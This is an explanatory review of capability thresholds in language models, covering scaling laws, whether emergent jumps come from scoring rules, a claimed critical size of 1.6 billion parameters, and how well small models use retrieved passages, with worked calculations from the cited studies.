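# Capability Thresholds in Language Models: Why Smaller Models Fail at Tasks Even When Given the Relevant Data

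## What it means to fail with the data in hand

A language model is a program that takes in text, computes a probability for every possible next piece, and writes by picking one piece after another. People use these models to answer questions about documents, work through tables and carry out long jobs in steps, and they often paste everything the job needs into the prompt. The strongest models now do much of this well, but smaller models often fail even when the prompt contains the right material. A small model may not know Hungarian tax law because it has less room to store facts, but its failure to use a tax table printed in the prompt is harder to explain. Researchers say a task has a capability threshold when success rises from near the minimum to a reliable level over a certain range of model sizes, and tasks that come with the necessary data have such thresholds too.

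Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a test that isolates the problem. The prompt lists a hundred common five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. The model then receives words from the list one at a time and must keep a running total of their numbers. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the total after those two is 57; "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring it down to −39. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, only simple addition. Sinha and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. Five of the seven got the first step right almost every time, but even for the best of them the chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 words, and smaller models went wrong sooner.

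### Parameters, computation and context

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Nearly all the models at issue here are Transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers, and for these the count follows from two dimensions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it at roughly

N ≈ 12 × (number of layers) × (width)²

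where the width is how many numbers the model carries along for each token, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. (The formula leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers in the first place.) A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 comes to about 1.5 billion parameters, the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

Training runs the model over a great deal of text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and nudges the parameters. The forward run costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the nudges costs about four more. So for N parameters and D tokens of text the training computation is

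C ≈ 6 × N × D

The "scale" of a language model can mean its number of parameters or the amount of computation used to train it. Within OpenAI's GPT-3 family (2020), the two rise together. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters, at 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and that of the 13-billion-parameter version at 2.3 × 10²². Both figures work out at about 300 billion tokens of training text, so a graph against parameters has the same shape as a graph against computation. Across families, the two can differ, so it matters which is meant. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the same company's Gopher (70 billion against 280 billion) but took a similar amount of computation, because DeepMind trained it on more text.

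The context is the text a model receives with the question: instructions, documents, tables, and the model's own earlier answers. In the running-total test, the previous total is part of the context because the model wrote it there. The other source of answers is parametric knowledge, which is what a model can get right from training alone.

Reasoning tokens are the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up the numbers for many words in one go, DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could not get beyond six words if it had to answer straight away. R1, its reasoning counterpart, got past a hundred. Comparing a small model that writes out its working with a large one that doesn't would therefore be a poor test of the effect of size.

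"Small" and "frontier" have no fixed meaning either. The largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study would have been by far the smallest in Sinha and colleagues' 2025 running-total test. The frontier, meaning the handful of most capable models at a given date, changes even faster. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles an index of general ability from many benchmarks. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

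Small models improve along with frontier models, but with a lag. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Even so, a claim that "small models can't do this" will probably be out of date in about a year unless it includes a parameter count, a date and a description of the test.

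### Four causes of a wrong answer

Suppose someone pastes a company's annual report into a prompt and asks by what percentage revenue grew between 2021 and 2024. The answer comes back wrong. Quite different things may have happened:

1. The report has no figure for 2021, and the model produced one from training or made one up. The fact was missing.
2. Both figures are in the report, but the answer rests on the wrong line of the table, or on some other number left over from training. The fact was there and the model did not find it or did not use it.
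3. The answer quotes both figures correctly and then divides by the wrong one. The operation failed.
4. The question covered forty subsidiaries. The model gets any one of them right when asked about it alone, but somewhere in the run of forty it slipped. The chain failed.

Failure with the data in hand means the last three. The missing fact is a different problem, and a fairly natural explanation is that a model needs enough parameters to hold the knowledge. Wei and colleagues looked at models' results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. They thought this might reflect a real minimum size for broad knowledge, at least for models that cannot look anything up. A smaller model can get around that minimum if it can look things up or if the user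 pastes the page into the prompt.

Providing the relevant text does not by itself fix the other causes of failure. Wei and colleagues list a case from the Gopher family in which supplying evidence for a fact-checking question began to help only at 7.1 billion parameters. The smaller versions of GPT-3 failed at three-digit sums, even though an addition problem contains every digit needed to solve it. In the running-total test, models looked up a number and added two numbers almost perfectly when Sinha and colleagues tested each step separately.

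All of these failures become rarer as models grow, which is one reason people treat them as the same problem. A tester can distinguish them by changing one thing at a time. The first test is to supply the missing figure and check whether the model then answers correctly. Another is to ask only for the relevant line of the report. A third is to provide the two numbers and ask only for the division. If the model divides correctly, the tester can make the task longer. The failures need different remedies. For example, a better search tool won't fix division errors, and a calculator won't help a model that reads the wrong row.

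Some failures are hard to classify. When Sinha and colleagues gave the model the numbers directly, so that it only had to keep the total, accuracy stayed much higher than on the full task but still declined slowly. It is hard to say whether that decline is a failure of the operation or of the chain. The difficulty seems to lie in doing the lookup while keeping track of the total, rather than in either skill alone. Other answers are marked wrong only because of their format. One 8-billion-parameter model lost points for writing out a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", when the test allowed only the result.

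### Where the idea of a threshold came from

The early work on scale found no thresholds at all. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and measured the loss of each one. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With enough text and enough training, it followed a simple law in the number of parameters:

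L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of about 3.9 at 1.5 million parameters, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2% for the right token, and a loss of 2.3 at 1.5 billion parameters, which corresponds to about 10%. Similar laws held for the amount of text and the amount of computation, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

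Prediction improves smoothly, and a developer can forecast by how much. But the loss is an average over every token in a large collection of web pages, and very few of those tokens are the last digits of a sum. A particular skill, such as addition, can therefore change suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

Wei and colleagues collected apparent cases of that in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, accuracy stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it, a rise that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' curve. They also called techniques emergent, such as writing out intermediate steps, if they are useless or harmful below a certain scale but helpful above it. The table gives some of their cases in which the prompt supplies the material for the answer. For techniques, the figures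 are for the scale at which the technique began to help.

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fact checking with the evidence supplied | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
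| Mathematical word problems, with the reasoning written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The single figures in the table are a little misleading. On three-digit addition, models score 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti et al., 2025), a survey whose scores are repeated in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025). Eight percent is far above chance, because a guess at a three-digit sum is almost never right, but it is too low to be useful to someone who needs sums done. The threshold here is better described as a range that starts around 13 billion parameters and has not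 quite ended at 175 billion. Researchers still dispute how much of such a jump comes from the way the test scores the answers.

In the first row, writing out the steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, while GPT-3 needed 175 billion, over four thousand times as many, to make progress on four and five digits. The comparison is uneven because the LaMDA models had extra training on the task, whereas GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt. A technique that starts to help may also still leave many sums wrong. Even so, the two rows make it hard to believe that addition requires a fixed model size. Wei and colleagues also said that better data or better training could bring an ability to smaller models.

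On the word-sense test in the last row, OpenAI's researchers found that their largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. They suspected the model's design or training was the cause, and suggested a different architecture. Google later scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters without making that change to the architecture, and the larger model did significantly better than chance. Failure at every size tried so far is therefore weaker evidence of a permanent limit than it seems.

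These parameter counts don't describe current models. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues could use adding a number below a hundred to a running total as their single step because 4-billion-parameter models already did it with high accuracy. A 6-billion-parameter model of GPT-3's generation got 1% on three-digit sums. The two tests differ in detail, but small models have clearly improved at addition. The 2022 observation still holds that a skill can be nearly absent at one scale and dependable at another, while the loss falls smoothly between them.

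The word "emergent" is more disputed. Krakauer and colleagues object that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has acquired a new and simpler description, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of single molecules, and that a jump on a benchmark is no evidence of this. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, treats novelty as its defining feature and notes that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is also necessary. "Threshold" here means only that success at a stated task, under a stated score and test condition, rose over a certain range of scale. AI developers' safety policies use "capability threshold" differently, for a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

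## How a threshold is measured, and when a jump comes from the scoring

To find the range of model sizes over which success at a task rises, a tester has to make choices that can each change the result. For the question about revenue growth in an annual report, the tester first needs models that differ in size and as little else as possible. These usually come from one family, because the developer will have trained them on much the same text and with similar methods. Every model should then get the same report, instructions, worked examples and allowance of reasoning tokens.

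The tester next chooses how to score the answers. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer after minor clean-up, such as removing stray spaces. Other scores give partial credit or use the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The tester then gives each model a few hundred questions and plots the share of right answers against model size, with size on a logarithmic axis.

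The points often form a stretched S. A common curve for that shape is

success(N) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + (M / N)^s)

where N is the number of parameters and g is what guessing would score (25% with four options, about zero for an open question). M is the size at which a model is halfway between guessing and perfection, and s sets how steep the rise is. If s is 1, going from a tenth of the way up to nine tenths takes an 81-fold increase in size. If s is 2, it takes a 9-fold increase. Estimating M and s requires several models on the slope itself, and few families have that many. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024), the researchers had four model sizes. They fitted straight lines, because a more elaborate curve might have followed the accidents of four points.

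A measured threshold also depends on the success rate chosen to count as crossing it. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models reach 5% somewhere between 6 and 13 billion parameters. They reach 50% somewhere between 13 and 175 billion, a range too wide to be much use, and none reaches 90%. Scores also vary by chance, and on a test of only 100 questions, a model whose true success rate is 50% can easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%.

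### How all-or-nothing scores produce jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many reported jumps come from the score and not from the models. Their reasoning starts from the smooth fall of the loss. A typical probability for the right token is p = e^(−loss), so it changes smoothly as well. Now suppose an answer takes k tokens and the test demands all of them. If mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of a right answer is

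p^k = e^(−k × loss)

The exponent is what bends the curve. For an answer with 10 parts it works out like this:

| Chance that each part is right (p) | Parts right on average, out of 10 | Whole answer right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest improvement in the table, and it adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49 points. (The same arithmetic applies to a long task in which every step has to be right.)

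Small tests make the curve look sharper still. At p = 0.5, a model gets the whole answer right on average once in 1,024 attempts. In 100 trials, it has about a 91% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that can't do the task. A tester would need about 3,070 trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the score, counting the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct each answer. On this score, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. They then returned to exact match with many more test questions, and every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly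 as p^k predicts.

The results on three-digit sums look less dramatic when scored per digit. If each answer is three independent digits, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. (Some sums have a fourth digit, so this is rough.) On whole answers, GPT-3 gained about 6 points for each doubling of size up to 13 billion parameters and about 19 points for each doubling after that. Per digit, the improvement is still large, but it slows from about 19 points per doubling to about 13.

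Scoring can also produce a jump on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the right option rises from 24% to 26% while that of the leading wrong option falls from 26% to 24%, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some tasks under this rule, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

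"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had marked many abilities as emergent. Claimed jumps appeared under only four of the collection's 39 main scoring rules, and more than 92% came from just two: exact match and the multiple-choice rule. That percentage would be more informative with a count of how often testers use those two rules. But BIG-Bench often applies several scores to one task, so the rarity of jumps under the other rules still suggests that the choice of score matters.

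Some jumps may be luck. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put it at around a million), and a few of those curves will look sharp by chance. The three researchers could also produce jumps deliberately through their choice of score. Small image networks reproduced pictures with steadily less error as they grew, but when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to arrive suddenly.

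### What smoother scores leave standing

People often need the whole answer to be right, however. If one of the ten digits in an account number is wrong, a bank transfer goes to the wrong account. For the sender, p¹⁰ is the correct score, and the difference between 11% and 60% is a real difference in how useful the model is.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't really dispute this. They accept that the best score depends on what people want, and they write that their paper should not be taken to mean that large models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public, telling Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads the argument more carefully, as one about prediction. If people call an ability emergent because nobody could have foreseen it,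 and a smoother score makes it foreseeable, they no longer have that reason to call it emergent. The jump in usefulness can still be real, but a developer who had tracked p could have seen it coming.

Forecasts from p depend on how the mistakes are distributed, though. Suppose a model gets 80% of all parts right. If the mistakes are scattered at random, it gets 11% of the ten-part answers fully right. If it answers four questions in five perfectly and gets every part of the fifth wrong, it gets 80% of them fully right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not strictly independent, although the assumption was close enough for GPT-3's arithmetic. A tester who reports only the per-part score therefore leaves out how often whole answers are right, which the user needs to know.

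A second reply is that some thresholds remain under smooth scores. The best evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted success at 12 tasks against each model's loss instead of its size. Models with equal loss did equally well, even when their sizes differed.

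On eight of the tasks, success rose from the start as the loss fell. These included two reading comprehension tests, in which the model receives an article and answers multiple-choice questions about it. On the other four tasks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were two exam collections (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval) and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The reading tests and the word problems both put the needed material in the prompt, but only the word problems showed a threshold.

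Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam collections with smooth measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also improved only once the loss was below the threshold. The Brier score is trickier. For a question with four options it adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better, and a model that gives 25% to everything scores

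0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

On a four-option question, a model that assigns all its probability to one option at random gets an average Brier score of 1.5. It could halve that score by spreading its probability evenly, without choosing the right option any more often. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score fell before the threshold, but it was still no better than the 0.75 of an even guess. The smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA may partly reflect the same drop in confidence.

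Du and colleagues found that success climbed gradually after the threshold. That weakens the case for sudden change, but the threshold is still hard to predict, because a flat line at 25% gives no hint of when it will start to rise. Du and colleagues also scored word problems by exact match and tried the smooth measures only on the exams, so the floor in GSM8K could still be an effect of scoring. They mention a proposal by Hu and colleagues (2023) to forecast emergent abilities with a score of "infinite resolution", meant to detect successes that an ordinary test would miss. Word problems would be a good place to try it.

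A threshold in loss becomes a threshold in size only if the amount of training text stays fixed. In that case the loss follows L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α, where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are constants that come from fitting the curve. The loss gets below a threshold η once

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smaller model reaches the same loss as a larger one when it is trained on more text. Du and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA-13B, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text. The loss figure of 2.2 holds only for models trained in the same way, since loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits words into tokens.

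Luck in training can also produce a jump. Training starts from random numbers and takes its text in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* includes results that split into two clusters across seeds in its list of discontinuities that smooth scores don't remove. Suppose each training run either masters a skill and scores 90%, or misses it and scores zero. If one run in ten masters it at a billion parameters and nine in ten do at ten billion, the average over many runs rises gradually from 9% to 81%. But a developer who trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump from zero to 90%, and the size at which it appears will depend partly on luck. Large models are so expensive that developers rarely train one twice to check.

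An average over questions can also hide opposing trends. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and the other half contain a tempting wrong option. As models grow, success on the easy half might rise from 40% to 60%, while success on the other half might fall from 40% to 20% because a slightly better model is more likely to notice the tempting option and choose it. The average would stay flat at 40%. Once models are good enough to reject the tempting option, both halves improve together and the average rises sharply. A tester who plotted the easy and hard questions separately would see the change coming.

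### The claim of a critical size at 1.6 billion parameters

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, reported that reasoning improves markedly above a critical size of about 1.6 billion parameters. They tested 23 models from six families, and every model wrote out its reasoning. One test, CommonsenseQA, consists of everyday multiple-choice questions with five options and depends largely on what the model learned in training. The other consists of small logic puzzles with invented words, and the prompt contains everything needed to solve them. For example, from "Sterpuses are transparent" and "Wren is a sterpus", the model has to prove that Wren is transparent.

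The main evidence is a gap on CommonsenseQA between two models of almost the same size. They differ in a good deal besides:

| | GPT-2 XL | Stable LM 2 1.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.542 billion | 1.644 billion |
| Year | 2019 | 2024 |
| Training text | 40 GB of web pages | Web pages, code, mathematics, fiction and text in many languages |
| Longest input, in tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Worked examples in the logic prompts | 3 | 8 |
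| Score on CommonsenseQA | 19.57% | 43.00% |

The extra 7% of parameters is very unlikely to have caused this. The line at 1.6 billion parameters falls where the old GPT-2 family ends. GPT-2 XL is its largest model, and the next model up the list is five years newer. Hsiao and Dutta acknowledge that OpenELM, Apple's family of small open models, is an exception to the pattern, and that family includes a model with 3 billion parameters.

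On the logic puzzles, results from newer small models count against the claimed threshold. Hsiao and Dutta place the threshold for proof by cases at around 1.1 billion parameters, because GPT-2 Large (762 million) scored 0% and an OpenELM model with 1.1 billion scored 53%. But the OpenELM model with 270 million parameters, about a third the size of GPT-2 Large, scored 41%, so there is no sign of a sharp jump within the OpenELM family. On proof by contradiction, GPT-2 XL scored 0% and a version of Stable LM 2 scored 22%, while a 270-million-parameter OpenELM scored 11%. With 100 questions per rule, the 22% could be off by 8 points either way. After fine-tuning on examples of such proofs, one 270-million-parameter OpenELM reached 46%.

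Some of the puzzles were easy for every model, so even in this one study there is no single size at which reasoning begins. These puzzles give the statements "Alex is earthy" and "Alex is an impus", and the model has to conclude that Alex is an earthy impus. Every model got more than 95% of them right, including a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

Training data is probably the largest confound, but there are several others:

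- *Instruction tuning*, which is extra training to follow requests. The Stable LM 2 version that scored 22% on proof by contradiction had been through it, with mathematics problems in the mix. GPT-2 XL had not. Krakauer and colleagues relay an argument that many apparent jumps come from this kind of tuning, together with larger models' better use of the examples in a prompt.
- *The prompt.* GPT-2 models saw three worked examples per logic puzzle and the rest saw eight, because eight would not fit into GPT-2's shorter input.
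- *The answer format.* On CommonsenseQA the scoring program looked for the words "So the answer is" followed by a letter in brackets. The smallest GPT-2 scored 4.18%, far below the 20% that guessing would give, so it must often have failed to produce an answer the program could read. Hsiao and Dutta take such failures as a weakness of models below the threshold. Yet Stable LM 2 1.6B, the model just above it, also gave more than 200 unreadable answers out of 1,221. Among its readable answers, more than 51% were right.
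- *Quantisation*, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, sometimes at a cost in accuracy. Hsiao and Dutta state the precision in these tests only for the two Gemma 2 models, which used 16 bits per number.
- *The settings for generating text.* Hsiao and Dutta set the "repetition penalty" to 0.0001 to stop models from returning nothing. In the software they used, 1 means no penalty and anything lower favours tokens that have already appeared. Such an extreme value pushes models towards reusing words from the prompt, and nobody knows whether it affects all six families equally.

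Model size may still matter. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters got the best CommonsenseQA score, 75.92%, and the harder proofs seem to favour larger models. But the comparison can't establish a particular parameter count as the threshold.

### What a threshold claim has to report

Much of the trouble would be visible to readers if every claim of a threshold came with a few facts:

- the family, parameter count and date of each model, the amount and kind of training text, any later tuning, and the precision of the weights;
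- the full prompt, including the number of worked examples and the limit on reasoning tokens;
- the score, plus a second score that gives partial credit to the same answers;
- the number of questions, the margin of error and the result that guessing would give;
- the number of answers that the scoring program couldn't read, kept apart from the wrong ones;
- the result at every size, split by difficulty where possible, with the number of training runs behind each point;
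- the level of success that counts as crossing, and the nearest tested sizes on either side.

For GPT-3 on three-digit addition, the result would then be roughly that success passed 50% somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, with a few examples in the prompt and exact match as the score. One model was tested at each size, and none in between. Another tester could check this result, though it is less striking than a critical size.

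## Finding and using an answer that is in the text

A model with a company's annual report in its prompt can still give the wrong revenue figure, because it used the wrong line or answered from memory. This failure matters most for small models, because developers usually give them documents to work from. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. A law firm can then run a small model on its own computers, without sending private files to anyone, and rely on the passages for the facts. This works only if the model can use the passages.

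### A test with the answer always in the prompt

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. Half came from Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough to answer a question, and half from HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, split into 100-word pieces.

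Each model first answered without any passages. Pandey counted a question as known to a model if the model's answer was an exact match, and as unknown otherwise. The models then answered with passages that ordinary search programs had picked. Four of them also answered with oracle context, meaning the experimenter put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so a wrong answer couldn't be due to the search. Pandey found these passages by searching for the reference answer as a string of text, which gave a match for 756 of the 1,000 questions. The table gives the results on those 756.

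| | SmolLM2 360M | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions known without passages | 1.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Unknown questions, ordinary search | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions, oracle passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known questions, ordinary search | 0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known questions, oracle passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

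Without passages, every model scores 0% on its unknown questions and 100% on its known ones, by definition. (The smallest model knew only 11 questions, so its zeros in the last two rows mean little.) With an oracle passage, the 7-billion-parameter model therefore gained 14.6 points on the questions it hadn't known and lost 41.6 points on the ones it had. Whether the passages helped overall depends on how many questions fall into each group:

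net change = (share unknown × gain) − (share known × loss)

For the 7-billion-parameter model this gives

- ordinary search: 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points
- oracle passages: 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 = +4.2 points

Ordinary search therefore left the model slightly worse off than no search, and even oracle passages only raised its overall score from 18.5% to about 23%. The same calculation for oracle passages gives a net gain of 4.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 4.9 at 3 billion, so the benefit hardly changed with size.

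The fifth model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was tested on 200 questions from Natural Questions. It scored 24% without passages and about 17% with passages from ordinary search, the only retrieval method it was tested with. Pandey concludes that for models of this size the bottleneck is using the text rather than finding it, and that adding retrieval often makes them perform worse.

### Whether the passages answered the questions

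A passage can contain the answer string without answering the question. One of Pandey's questions is which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. A passage about a football match in Denmark would pass the string check because it contains the word "Denmark", but a reader would learn nothing about Jutland from it.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a better criterion. A context is sufficient for a question if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the context. This is a strict test, as the paper's examples show. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. If the answer depends on several facts, the text has to supply the connections between them. The answer in the text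 may be false, because the definition concerns only what the text supports. For the same reason, a reader can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, marking whether each context was sufficient to answer its question, and tested several automatic raters against these labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human label in 93.0% of cases (107). A check for whether the reference answer appears in the text matched it in 80.9% (93). The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. About 13% of the contexts that passed the text check were insufficient, and the check rejected about 24% of the sufficient ones.

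The string check probably did much worse in Pandey's study. Joren and colleagues checked contexts that were mostly on topic, whereas Pandey searched a collection of passages for the string itself. That collection covered 2% of Wikipedia, so if each answer were explained in only one article, it would include the right article for about 20 of the 1,000 questions. Wikipedia repeats many facts across articles, so the true number must be higher, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 756. For the HotpotQA half of the questions, one 100-word passage will rarely contain all the facts needed.

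Some of the errors may therefore not be failures to use the passage. When asked who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, one model replied that it couldn't determine this from the provided context. Pandey counted the reply as a failure because the passage contained Andrew Lloyd Webber's name. But the prompt had told the model to answer from the context, so the reply was correct if the passage mentioned him without connecting him to the music. Refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures. Another 61% were answers with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which Pandey takes as a sign that the model ignored it. A model would also give such answers if the passage was irrelevant and it answered from memory.

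Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and reports that leaving out the worst 15% changed the scores by at most one point. That would be reassuring if only a small minority of the passages were bad, but removing 15% would also change little if most of them were.

Pandey did not test a frontier model on the same 756 passages. A score of 90% would have shown that the fault lay with the small models, and a score of 30% that it lay mostly with the passages. The small models' scores hint that the passages were mostly at fault. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, success on unknown questions rose by about two points for each doubling of size. Pandey suggests that passing 50% may take a model larger than 7 billion parameters, but at that rate it would take one with nearly a quadrillion. Improvement this slow is more likely to come from questions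 that nobody could answer from the passages.

If most of the oracle passages were off the point, they differed little in quality from ordinary ones, which would also explain another of Pandey's findings. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, oracle passages did about as much damage to known answers as ordinary ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pandey infers instead that the mere presence of text does the harm, whatever its quality.

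### Other reasons the scores came out low

The way Pandey chose the known questions exaggerates the loss on them, because a group that starts at 100% correct can only stay there or fall. For example, a model might be so unsure about 200 questions that any change to the prompt gives it a new 50% chance of answering each one correctly. On the first run, it gets about 100 right, and these go into the known group. On the second run, it gets about 50 of those wrong and about 50 of the other 100 right. The known group appears to have lost half its answers, even though the model still gets about 100 of the 200 right. Pandey could have measured this effect by rewording the questions and asking them again without passages, but reports no such control.

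The net formula avoids this problem because chance gains and losses cancel out. The 3-point fall with ordinary search is therefore better evidence of harm than the 41.6-point loss on known questions. In a pilot with 200 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% without passages and 12.0% with them. Telling it to use the passages only if they helped raised its score to only 12.5%. Something about the added text seemed to lower the score, and the instruction to rely on it was not the main cause.

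Requiring an exact match lowered the scores too. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3-billion-parameter model replied with a full sentence saying that construction took place between 1887 and 1889. The reference answer was "1889", so the reply counted as wrong. Giving credit for such answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. The scoring also affected which questions counted as unknown, because a question would have been put in that group if the model gave the right answer in a full sentence on the first run.

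Pandey also quantised the four smaller models to 4 bits per number. Llama 3.1 ran at 16 bits and also got worse with ordinary search, so quantisation can't explain that result. But Llama 3.1 had no oracle run, so every oracle result comes from a quantised model.

### Small models with better documents

Three of the same models did far better in *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 small models on 500 questions in Russian from five collections and supplied the reference documents for each question. The models ran on ordinary processors without a graphics card. Three language models scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 1. The table compares those scores with Pandey's oracle results for known and unknown questions combined.

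| Model | Pandey: exact match | Baturova and colleagues: judged correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 4B (instruct version) | not tested | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | not tested | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | not tested | 0.73 |

The columns aren't on the same scale, because a judge can give half marks while exact match counts an answer as either right or wrong. Also, 100 of the Russian questions need only a yes or a no, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, got 0.47 with no documents. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 8B were also two of the three judges, so two of the top models were partly grading their own answers. Still, Baturova and colleagues also compressed the Qwen models, to 4 or 5 bits, so compression probably didn't limit their scores in Pandey's test. Documents that belong to the question and more generous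 scoring are more likely explanations for the difference.

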